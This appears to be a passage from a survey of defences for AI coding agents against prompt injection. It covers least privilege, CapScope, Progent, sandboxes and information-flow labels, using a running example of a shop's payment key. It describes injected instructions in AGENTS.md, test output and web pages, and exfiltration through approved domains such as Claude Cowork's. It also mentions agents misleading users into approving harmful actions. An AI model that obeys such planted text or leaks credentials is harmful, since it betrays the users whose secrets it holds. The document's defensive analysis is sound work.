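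The formula overstates the danger when the same text appears repeatedly. Suppose 1% of attack texts always work on a certain model and the other 99% never do. The average rate is 1%, but an agent that reads one randomly chosen text 100 times has only a 1% chance of leaking anything. If it reads 100 different texts, the chance rises to 63%.

In the Opus 4.6 tests on graphical interfaces, attempts were not independent. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, about 86% of cases would have had at least one success within ten attempts, but the reported rate was 78.6% after 200. Some attacks evidently had a much better chance than others, and repeated attempts helped less than the formula predicts, though they still raised the success rate more than fourfold.

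### One developer and a widely used product

A rate below 1% is good reason for the shop's developer to use a coding agent for ordinary work. If the agent read five planted texts in a year, each with a 0.42% chance of causing a leak, the chance of losing the keys that year would be about 2%. The developer can weigh that risk, and the harm a stolen payment key could do, against the small effort of moving the key out of the project folder. Moving it also protects against attacks that no test has covered, so the low rate is a poor reason to leave it there.

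Asking the developer to approve every command is unlikely to help much, judging by Anthropic's own study. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice suits occasional important decisions better than a long series of prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests, so they seem to think harder about plans than about individual requests.

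The company that makes the agent has to add up the exposures of all its users. At 0.1% per exposure, a million exposures would lead to about 1,000 successful attacks. At 0.001%, they would still lead to about ten. To support a rate that low, a test would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a single success.

Attacks may also succeed against many users at once. Users of a product mostly run the same few models with the same default settings, so an attack that works on one developer's machine will probably work on many others until the company changes the product. An attacker who finds instructions that work can put them in a popular package or on a widely read documentation page, where reaching 10,000 agents takes no more work than reaching one. A company can reasonably use low attack success rates in tests to decide that a model is ready for release, but it should still design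 the product assuming that some users' agents will follow an attacker's instructions.

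## Limiting permissions to the task and the step

The coding agent in the shop example can leak the payment key because its permissions cover far more than one small repair. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard rule against this, which is that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

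This rule, least privilege, was expected mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves an investigator fewer programs to check after something goes wrong. Under a companion rule, a system should refuse everything that isn't on a list of permitted actions. People notice a mistake in such a list because it usually blocks something legitimate, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for years.

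### What counts as the job

Unlike a compiler, a coding agent does a different job with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to post anything.

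A person or a program has to work out the new permissions, and by then the agent's context may contain text that strangers wrote in the issue. Clearing the context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Christodorescu and colleagues treat how to update permissions securely in this situation as an open research problem.

Tasks also expand for legitimate reasons. An agent summarising one issue might find that it depends on another and read that one too, as the user would probably want. A rule limiting the agent to the literal request would prevent this, but if the agent could follow any lead, an attacker could plant one to misdirect it.

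### Permissions per user, product, task and step

An organisation can set an agent's permissions once for each user, once for each product, or again for every task or step.

| Permissions set per | What the shop's agent could do during the repair |
|---|---|
| User | Anything the developer's account can do, including opening SSH keys |
| Product | Whatever the settings allow in every session, such as reading the project and using the network |
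| Task | Read the project, edit the checkout module and run the tests |
| Step | Run the tests without editing anything, then edit the checkout module without running anything |

Product settings have to cover every task the developer gives the agent, so they nearly always allow more than the current task needs. Permissions set for a single task or step can be much tighter, but they require a new decision each time, and a wrong decision can stop the work.

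Permissions that nobody revisits also tend to become dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that handles purchasing. Its owners give it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and review that access only when they install the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments.

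The guidance recommends limiting permissions to the exact resources, operations and period that a job requires. If a sub-task needs more permissions, the system should grant them for that sub-task and withdraw them immediately afterwards. It should also check every request as it arrives, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date.

### A separate identity for the agent

An agent that runs under the developer's account has all of the developer's rights, and its actions are hard to distinguish from the developer's in the operating system's logs. The agencies therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrowly defined roles can reach sensitive data that nobody meant it to have. One wrong permission may do more harm in an agent than in an ordinary automated service, because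 an agent can work across several systems in a single job.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how such an identity can carry permissions for one task. A user's request creates a task token, which records who asked, which agent is acting and what the task is for. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a particular resource and action. In OpenAI's example, a developer wants an agent to fix a parser bug in a private repository. The agent's permissions let it read the code, run approved tests and submit a draft of the fix for review, but not merge it. If the agent follows a planted instruction to disable a security test, it can propose that change, but the repository's rules stop the change from reaching the live product.

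Some designs keep the valuable credential away from the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains how the web version of Claude Code sends finished work to GitHub. The agent runs in a sandbox with a limited credential that only a proxy outside the sandbox accepts. The proxy checks the request, including whether it goes to the branch the user configured, and then attaches the real GitHub token. Injected text can't make the agent reveal that token, because the token never enters the sandbox, but it could still make the agent add other private text to the branch.

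Short-lived credentials mostly help after a theft, by limiting how long a thief can use them. They give less protection against an injected agent, which acts while its credentials are valid. In Adversa AI's demonstration, the file arrived 28 seconds after the attack began, so a ten-minute credential would still have been valid. OpenAI notes that stopping a task may not cancel a token that another service has already received.

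Giving an agent its own identity doesn't show whether the person instructing it is authorized to make the request. The agencies describe an update agent that can write almost anywhere on company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to.

### How CapScope decides what a task needs

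CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues built on the open-source agent Pi, sets permissions for the task and then for each part of it. It is designed for jobs that an orchestrator agent divides among sub-agents, each with its own context.

Before any agent reads the project, CapScope makes a separate call to a language model to predict which files the task will need and which commands the agents will have to run. The model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files and folders, but not their contents. Ordinary code checks the prediction, turns it into a set of permissions and freezes that set as the task's ceiling. The harness stores the ceiling outside the context, where the agents can't change it.

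Instructions planted inside a file can't affect the permission ceiling, because the ceiling is set before any model reads the file. File names are a weak point, because a stranger can contribute a file whose name contains instructions, as in the attack on Copilot Chat that Tenable reported. Bouras and colleagues did not include that kind of attack in their evaluation.

### Creating, narrowing and using a capability

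Each permission in CapScope is a capability, written Cap[*e*, *φ*]. Here *e* is an effect (Read, Write or Exec), and *φ* is a test that accepts or rejects the arguments of a tool call. A capability covers a tool call if the call has the effect *e* and *φ* accepts its arguments. For example, a Write capability for the `src` folder covers writes to any path inside that folder.

CapScope resolves links and shortcuts in a path before checking it, so a path that starts in `src` but leads outside it fails. It also splits a compound command and checks each part, so permission to run the tests doesn't extend to a second command joined to the test command.

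Three rules govern the capabilities:

- **Mint** creates them. Only the harness can do this, and only from trusted input, which here means the developer's request and the list of file names.
- **Derive** narrows them for a sub-agent. The orchestrator asks for the permissions that it thinks the sub-agent needs, and the harness keeps only those that fall within the ceiling.
- **Invoke** uses them. The harness runs a tool call only if the agent that proposed it holds a capability that covers it.

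Derive compares two capabilities with the same effect. It accepts a requested test *φ*′ only if a test *φ* in the ceiling accepts everything that *φ*′ accepts:

for all arguments *a*, *φ*′(*a*) ⇒ *φ*(*a*)

The orchestrator can therefore turn permission to write anywhere in `src` into permission to write one file, but not the reverse. Each sub-agent has its own store of capabilities, and the harness checks the sub-agent's tool calls against that store alone. The three rules ensure that every action an agent takes through its tools traces back to a Mint. If the user approves nothing further during the task, no injected text can take any agent beyond the ceiling.

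An agent in CapScope asks for a file by name, and the harness looks up whether that agent may have it, so Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor. In Hardy's solution, a customer would hand over a capability instead of a name.

### A false message about a signing key

In the paper's main example, a developer asks for a fix to a login module's failing tests. The ceiling allows the agents to read the project, write in `src`, and run the tests and a type checker. The orchestrator creates a sub-agent called the runner and lets it read the test folder and run the tests. A second sub-agent, the patcher, will edit the source code.

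A contributor has planted a test file that prints a message whenever the tests run. The message looks like an automated notice that the project's signing key has been replaced, and it includes a new value to put in `src/auth/keys.py`. The application uses this key to prove that its login tokens are genuine, so an attacker who chose the key could forge tokens and log in as anyone.

| What the runner tries to do | Fixed policy | Task policy | CapScope |
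|---|---|---|---|
| Read a test file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run the tests, which print the message | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write the attacker's key into the source code | Allowed, because no rule forbids this file | Allowed, because the repair requires source edits | Refused, because the runner has no Write capability |

The fixed policy is a list of forbidden files and commands, and an ordinary source file isn't on it. The task policy permits only what the repair needs, but all the agents share it, so letting the patcher write source code also lets the runner write it. CapScope can give that permission to the patcher alone, and it doesn't have to detect that the message is an attack.

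The runner can still report the supposed new key to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator acted on the report and assigned the edit to the patcher, the patcher would have permission to make it. Separate stores protect the source code here only if the orchestrator doesn't pass on the attacker's request as a new subtask.

### A trial with 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. The bugs included an off-by-one error in date code and a wrong comparison in a fee calculation. They planted instructions in the README, `AGENTS.md`, a skill file, a source code comment, and the test output. The instructions were to run a utility in the project or write to a project file. These actions could be normal maintenance but were not part of the repair.

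Each planted action left a distinctive marker on the disk, so the researchers could check whether it took effect without relying on the agents' logs. They compared four arrangements, with three attempts at each combination, for a total of 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs. Every run used the same model, Qwen3.5-flash, and the same team of an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests.

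| Arrangement | Attack took effect | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed policy | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Task policy | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy blocked paths such as `.env` and commands such as `curl`, a tool for sending web requests. It made almost no difference, because the planted actions were not on its list. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in lists of prohibitions. The task policy, which a model wrote before any agent read the planted text, stopped some attacks by removing permissions that no part of the repair needed.

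With CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness let it through in only three. If the runs were independent, three in 75 would be consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 11%. Even the top of that range is far below the 44% under the task policy. The four-run difference in successful repairs between CapScope and ambient authority is small enough to be chance.

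Much of the improvement probably depends on dividing the work among agents. A single agent that reads the project, runs the tests and edits the code needs all of the task's permissions at once. CapScope could then enforce only the ceiling, and the result might be closer to the task policy's 33 than to three. The shop's developer, like many others, runs a single agent and would have to change how they work to get the full benefit.

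The extra time is harder to interpret. Five runs under CapScope reached the 900-second limit, which pulled the mean well above the median of 208 seconds. The model proposed the planted action in 34 runs, repeatedly in 27 of them, and each refusal led to more model calls. Every run in the trial contained an attack, so the figures don't measure how much CapScope slows down ordinary work.

### Three attacks and seven failed repairs

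All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`. It was also the most effective place to plant instructions under the task policy, with 11 of 15 attempts there succeeding. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can get past CapScope. A sub-agent may receive more permission than its subtask needs, such as write access to a whole folder when it has to change one file. Or planted text may influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the sub-agent receives the permission the attacker wants.

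In both cases the action is within the ceiling, and the harness correctly applies the permissions it was given. The mistake happens earlier, when the orchestrator requests those permissions. The harness loads `AGENTS.md` automatically, so text planted there can reach the model that decides which permissions each sub-agent gets.

CapScope's seven failed repairs had three different causes:

- In two runs, the first prediction left out permission to write the source file that contained the bug.
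- In two, the runner worked out the correct edit but had no permission to make it, and the work never reached the patcher.
- In three, the tests were passing at the end, but the session had run out of time.

Only the first two runs failed because the ceiling was too low. Predicting from file names is fairly easy in a small project with one bug. Bouras and colleagues expect that large refactors and dependency changes may lead to more omissions and more requests for the user's approval.

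### Unwanted changes and leaked data

The trial measured unwanted writes and commands. No run tested whether an agent would send a secret to an outsider, and Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope "is not a confidentiality mechanism". An agent that is allowed to read one file and write to another can still copy private data between them.

CapScope's limits on reading are also looser than its limits on writing. In the trial, agents could read the whole repository by default. The command rules allow standard search tools, which can open files outside the folders a sub-agent's Read capabilities cover. A permitted test command can also run any code in the project, including code that reads secrets. Bouras and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox for this reason.

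CapScope would probably still block the simplest version of the leak from the shop. When the request is to fix a failing test, the first model call is unlikely to permit a command that contacts an outside server, so the harness would refuse the upload described in the stranger's paragraph. But the agent could instead copy the payment key into a source file it may edit, and the key would leak if the developer published that file without noticing.

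### Progent's rules can change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system whose permissions change as the task develops. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the rules must expand to allow reading messages and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules can then narrow to allow posts only to that name.

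One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to comply, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent then posts the summary and finishes the task.

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request alone. After each tool call, the model first decides whether the rules might need an update, without seeing what the tool returned. If they might, it reads the result and proposes new rules. Planted text can influence this proposal, so Progent checks it with an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions about formulas. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow, and let *P*′ be the proposed rules. The solver tests whether

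*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If an update to the rules allows nothing that the old rules did not, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the update expands the agent's permissions and someone has to approve it. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, because the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals.

Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a collection of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time.

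| How Progent handled changes to the rules | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| It kept the initial rules throughout | 2.5% |
| It accepted every change automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion | 0% |

In a second collection of tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

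The 1.0% result did not depend on the solver's guarantee, because Progent accepted every expansion in that setting. The low rate came from the quality of the rules that the model wrote. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool's output may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. Progent's check submits such a change for approval, which protects the user only if the approver refuses. The tests also did not cover coding, where a single command can do far more than a tool that posts a message.

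CapScope and Progent differ on whether what an agent learns during a task can expand its permissions. Suppose the shop's repair required a script that only `docs/testing.md` mentions. CapScope would refuse to run the script unless its first prediction had included it. Progent could propose adding the script, but it would be relying on a page that a stranger had edited. Progent's solver can establish that the new rules allow more, but not whether the page is right about the script.

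### Asking the user for more permission

Both systems can leave such cases to a person. CapScope can ask the user to approve a single extra capability, which counts as a new Mint, although the researchers turned this off in their trial. Saltzer and Schroeder called the general idea a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates a chance for human judgement.

People review permission requests less carefully when they see them often. Anthropic called this "approval fatigue" in 2025, when it introduced sandboxing to reduce the number of prompts. In its later study, only 13.6% of testers rejected a clearly dangerous command. Fitting permissions to the task can help by making requests rarer. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes to Progent's rules expanded permissions. At that rate, a task with 50 changes would need about three approvals if only expansions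 required them.

Even when an agent rarely asks for permission, its requests can mislead the developer. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published by a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, includes cases in which an agent's confident explanation persuaded people to approve something harmful. In the shop, the agent might ask for network access "to prepare the tests", repeating the reason given in the stranger's paragraph, and the developer would then be judging an explanation that came from the attacker.

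The wording of a request can make this less likely. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource involved and the destination, as well as the name of the service. The shop's developer would be more likely to refuse a request to send the contents of `.env` to an unfamiliar address than a request to allow network access for test preparation. The harness can write such a detailed request from the tool call, without using the model's explanation.

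The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, planted text could lead the agent to treat an upload as routine and skip approval. The agencies suggest human checks on actions such as sending outgoing network traffic and deleting critical records. Checking all outgoing traffic would suit an agent that rarely goes online, but a coding agent that downloads packages all day would soon tire its user with approval requests.

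### Least agency

OWASP's list also promotes "least agency". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, this means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Two agents with the same permissions can have different levels of autonomy. If one stops for approval before every outgoing request and the other works unattended all night, the second can do much more damage before anyone checks.

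Other writers use the term in different ways. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* uses it to mean granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task, which is nearly the same as least privilege. Zenity's *The Permission Boundary Myth* uses it more broadly to include the order of an agent's actions, the conditions for each one and who oversees them. Zenity gives the example of a `.env` file leak like the one at the shop. Conventional security tools record such a leak as two routine actions.

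Zenity's version usefully adds a rule about the order of actions, which least privilege as usually applied lacks. Usage control could enforce part of it, for example by requiring approval for network requests once the agent has opened `.env`. But Zenity, which sells security products for agents, mainly recommends monitoring what the agent is trying to do and comparing that with its declared task. Such a monitor might well detect an upload in the middle of a test repair. Detection depends on judgement, though, and the monitor can make the same mistake as the agent if it relies on reasoning that the attacker's text has already influenced.

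OpenAI offers a more concrete measure of autonomy: the most consequential result an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For the shop's agent, that result is the loss of the payment key. Requiring a person to review the finished repair wouldn't change that result, because the key would be lost before the review.

### Tasks that need both the secret and the network

Even perfectly chosen permissions prevent a leak only when the task doesn't need everything the leak requires. Three jobs from the shop illustrate this.

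| Task | Needs `.env` | Needs the network | What remains possible without unneeded permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the one-cent error, with all packages installed | Yes, for the currency settings | No | The agent can read the keys but can't send them |
| Update an outside package to its latest version | No | Yes | The agent can send data but can't read the keys |
| Find out why the payment provider rejects the shop's key | Yes | Yes | The agent can read the keys and send them |

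Least privilege works well for the first two tasks. If the limits also apply to the commands the agent runs, they block the direct route to the stranger's server, however persuasive the planted text is. The update could still leak source code, which the agent has to read.

In the third task, the agent has to read the key, contact the provider and probably search the web for the error message. Even if the developer removes access to the SSH keys and every unrelated file, the agent will still have everything the leak requires. Progent states that its system doesn't defend against such attacks, which stay within the least privilege for the user's task.

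Dividing the third task between sub-agents would help somewhat. One sub-agent could test the key with the provider while another, without access to `.env`, searched the web. But the first would report to the orchestrator, and if the report included the key, the orchestrator might copy the key into the second sub-agent's instructions. CapScope checks each agent's tool calls but not the information agents pass to one another. The attack would therefore depend on more mistakes by the agents, but none of those mistakes would break a rule.

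Sometimes the developer can reduce the access a task needs. A proxy like the one Anthropic uses for GitHub could attach the payment key to requests to the provider, so that the agent could investigate the rejection without reading the key. This works for passwords and keys, which only have to accompany a request, but not for confidential source code or a customer's bug report, which the agent has to read to do its job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are much stricter and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude a good deal of ordinary programming.

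The third task lacks confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in a separate glossary entry as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release that data.

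## Controlling where data can go

An agent that investigates a rejected payment key has to read the key and use the network, so limits on its permissions cannot stop it from sending the key to the wrong place. Preventing that requires a control on where data can go, and the most widely available one is a sandbox.

### File isolation and network isolation

Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code has two parts. File isolation limits which folders a command can read or change. Network isolation sends all traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved servers. Both limits also apply to any program a command starts, so a test script can reach no more than the command that launched it.

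Anthropic argues that network restrictions and file restrictions each fail without the other. If the network is open, an agent under an attacker's influence can send out any file it can read, such as an SSH key. If the network is restricted but the agent can write anywhere, it can change a file that programs outside the sandbox use. For example, it could add a command to the file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, which would later run with the developer's full network access.

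A sandbox can block outgoing data without judging why the agent is sending it, whereas a model or human reviewer has to make that judgement. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step was to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have worked.

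### What current agents enforce by default

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, when Claude Code's sandbox is on, commands can write only inside the working folder and need the user's approval to contact a new domain. But they can still read almost every file on the computer, including SSH keys, unless the user blocks particular folders. Only the network limit prevents a command from sending those keys out.

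The sandbox also has gaps that a developer might not expect. It covers shell commands but not Claude Code's built-in file tools, which follow the permission rules instead. By default, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it outside the sandbox.

Codex starts with its sandbox on. In its cloud version, a setup phase can use the network and the project's secrets, for instance to download packages. Codex deletes the secrets before the agent begins, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. By default, web searches use an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so a search doesn't send a request to the page's owner.

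A developer can easily lose much of this protection by turning on network access for local commands, because Codex then allows every destination until they also turn on a separate filtering feature. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's stricter policy for its own staff. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

### Leaks through approved destinations

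A list of approved destinations would have blocked the stranger's server in the shop example. But it controls only which server receives the data, and an approved server may pass the data on to an attacker.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported a leak of this kind in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine that could contact very few domains, including the one for Anthropic's API. In PromptArmor's demonstration, hidden instructions led Cowork to upload a user's loan document, which contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload required no human approval. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had earlier found the same weakness in Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without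 fixing it.

Anthropic later confirmed the leak and wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly". The proxy had let the files through because their destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now suggests thinking of each approved domain as a "capability grant", because approving a domain also allows everything a program can do there. Its fix is a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential, so an upload to someone else's account fails.

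Anthropic could write that check because it knows how its own service identifies accounts. A developer would need a similar check for every other approved service that accepts uploads or publishes text. GitHub does both, and the agents in Comment and Control published the stolen keys there. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can let data leak. Claude Code's standard proxy doesn't examine encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a request to GitHub that downloads a package from one that publishes a password.

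Even the user's inbox can be an unsafe destination for data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses a Microsoft agent that could email its user without approval. The emails could contain images stored on outside servers, and loading those images when the user opened a message could send data to an attacker.

### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control labels data and checks the labels before the data goes anywhere. Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) and noted that most access controls govern immediate access to an object but not where its contents can go next.

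In Denning's model, every file, variable and user belongs to a security class. The notation *A* → *B* means that information in class *A* may flow to class *B*, and *A* ⊕ *B* is the class of anything computed from data in both. For example, a summary that draws on a medical record and a financial record belongs to the class "medical and financial" and may flow only to places cleared for both.

Suppose a program computes a value from items in classes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and stores it somewhere with class *B*. The operation is secure only if

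*A*₁ ⊕ *A*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B*

Under a few reasonable assumptions, the classes form a lattice, so any two classes have a single least restrictive class that covers both. Combined data therefore always has a definite label. The flow relation is also transitive: if *A* → *B* and *B* → *C*, then *A* → *C*. A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation in it is secure.

A list of permitted actions lacks this property, so it could not stop the shop's agent from publishing a test log that contained the project's settings. With labels, the log takes on the settings' class as soon as a command prints the settings into it, so the later attempt to publish the log fails the check.

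Information can also flow without anyone copying it. In Denning's example, a program sets *b* to 0 only if *a* is 0. If *b* was not 0 beforehand, anyone who sees *b* afterwards can work out whether *a* was 0. Denning calls this an implicit flow. It is harder to track than a copy, because information passes even when the program skips the instruction that changes *b*.

### The rule for sending

An agent needs to label data for trust as well as secrecy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a secrecy label that lists who may read an item and a trust label that marks it as trusted or untrusted. When an agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people who may read both items may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a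 summary of the two.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so Costa and colleagues give each output the combined label of everything in the context.

Let *t* be the trust label of what the agent wants to send, *R* the set of people who may read it, and *D* the set of people who can see the destination. There are two possible checks:

- Secrecy: *D* ⊆ *R*, so everyone at the destination may read the data.
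- Trust: *t* = trusted, so no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

Requiring both gives the strongest protection, but an agent that had read one stranger's comment could then no longer look anything up online. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, use a more practical rule, which allows a send if either check passes:

*D* ⊆ *R* or *t* = trusted

Public data can then go anywhere, but private data can go to someone outside *R* only if the agent based the decision to send it entirely on trusted text.

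### The shop's repair with labels

Suppose the shop's code is public, every file in the repository counts as untrusted, and running the tests does not open `.env`. Only the developer writes `.env`, so it is trusted but private.

| Step | Label of the new material | Label of the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for the repair | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | No check needed |
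| The agent runs the test and reads the code | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| It reads `docs/testing.md` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| It looks up a page of online documentation | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed, because the context holds nothing private |
| It reads `.env` | Trusted, developer only | Untrusted, developer only | Allowed |
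| It tries to send the keys to the stranger's server | None | Unchanged | Refused, because both checks fail |
| It corrects the rounding error | None | Unchanged | Allowed, and the edited file takes the context's label |

The agent can read `.env` for any reason, as it could under an ordinary access check. Its attempt to send data out fails because the label on its context records that it has read both private data and a stranger's text. The check doesn't depend on identifying that text as an attack, so the stranger can't get around it by rewording the text.

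The same labels also restrict harmless work. Once the agent has opened `.env`, it needs approval to look up another documentation page, because the address it requests could contain a key. The corrected checkout module also becomes private, so the developer would have to approve publishing it even though it contains nothing from `.env`.

Three recent systems are designed to recover some of this lost work. CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions, and PACT checks smaller pieces of each action.

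### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, plans the work from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. Bouras and colleagues describe it as a planner with two language models, capabilities and a custom interpreter. The first model writes the plan as a program, and the interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it within fixed restrictions. When the plan needs a fact from an email or a web page, the second model reads that text in isolation.

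A stranger's text therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still supply a false fact, so the system also has to check what the plan does with the information. The design assumes that the user's request is honest and that the first model can write a correct program from it.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test Progent. CaMeL blocked every attack with all five models, but completed only 11% to 31% of the tasks, compared with 21% to 61% for an agent with no defence. Fan and colleagues built a competing system and used models much weaker than today's best, so CaMeL might do better in an independent test with stronger models.

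CaMeL also uses a lot of computation. *CapLite* (2026) describes a simpler defence. In tests on 15 small open-weight models, it completed about as many tasks under attack as CaMeL did, with 18% of the tokens. The same tests showed that letting a small model write its own plan or security policy is risky, because its mistakes then become part of the defence.

This approach works poorly for repairing software. The request "fix the failing test" doesn't specify which file contains the error or how to correct it. The model has to read the project to find out, and the project is untrusted.

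### FIDES hides what the agent need not read

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. If a result would lower the trust of the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents. For example, the agent can forward three emails to a colleague by putting the variable in the body of a message.

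When the agent needs information from the hidden text, it can query a second model that has no tools, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, or to an item from a short list. A stranger's email might still cause a wrong answer to "Is there a meeting request?", but a one-word answer can hardly contain new instructions.

If the labels are correct, FIDES guarantees that private data will not flow directly to anyone not permitted to read it. It does not cover implicit flows, so someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, might still infer something about the data. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because also preventing implicit flows would forbid most useful work once the agent had read anything private.

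They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The figures for completed tasks are averages over the four types of work, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The label checks stopped the attacks with or without hidden variables. The variables recovered about 8 percentage points of the lost work, and 16 points with o1, a stronger model, but FIDES with GPT-4o still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues also assigned the labels with unusually good knowledge of the attacks, marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A developer has to assign labels without knowing where an attack will appear.

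Many of the blocked tasks resemble ordinary software work. In several banking tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked these by design, because an outsider could have written the file. It would block many of the setup steps in `docs/testing.md` for the same reason, including the genuine ones.

### PACT checks each argument

Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, applies separate rules to the parts of a tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their manager. The page should determine the body of the email but never the recipient. A check that applies one rule to the whole call either blocks the legitimate email or lets the page change the recipient.

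PACT gives each argument in a tool call a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role a minimum level of trust. Trusted constants rank highest, followed by the user, tool output and external text. If the agent combines values, the result keeps all their origins and takes the lowest of their trust levels. PACT refuses the call if any argument falls below the minimum for its role or comes from a forbidden source. In a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80% when Fan and colleagues removed the record of origins from earlier steps.

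In the shop, PACT would block the agent from sending the keys to the stranger's server, because the address came from the testing page. But the stranger's paragraph might instead persuade the agent to post the keys in a comment on the shop's public bug tracker. The developer chose that destination, and comments may contain text from many sources, so PACT would allow the comment unless the rules for comments also excluded anything from `.env`.

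PACT's guarantee depends on correct roles and records of origin. When software assigned these automatically for 20 real tools, 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins were right. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that put harmful text in an argument where outside text is allowed.

Fan and colleagues compared the systems on AgentDojo. With the three strongest models, CaMeL and PACT both blocked all the attacks.

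| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Attacks resisted with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% |
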